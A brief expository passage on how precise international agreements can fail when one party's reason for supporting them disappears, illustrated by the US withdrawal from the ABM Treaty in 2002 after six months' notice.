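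Precise agreements can also fail if one party's reason for supporting them disappears. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States decided it wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea and withdrew in 2002. The treaty required six months' notice, so Russia had some warning.
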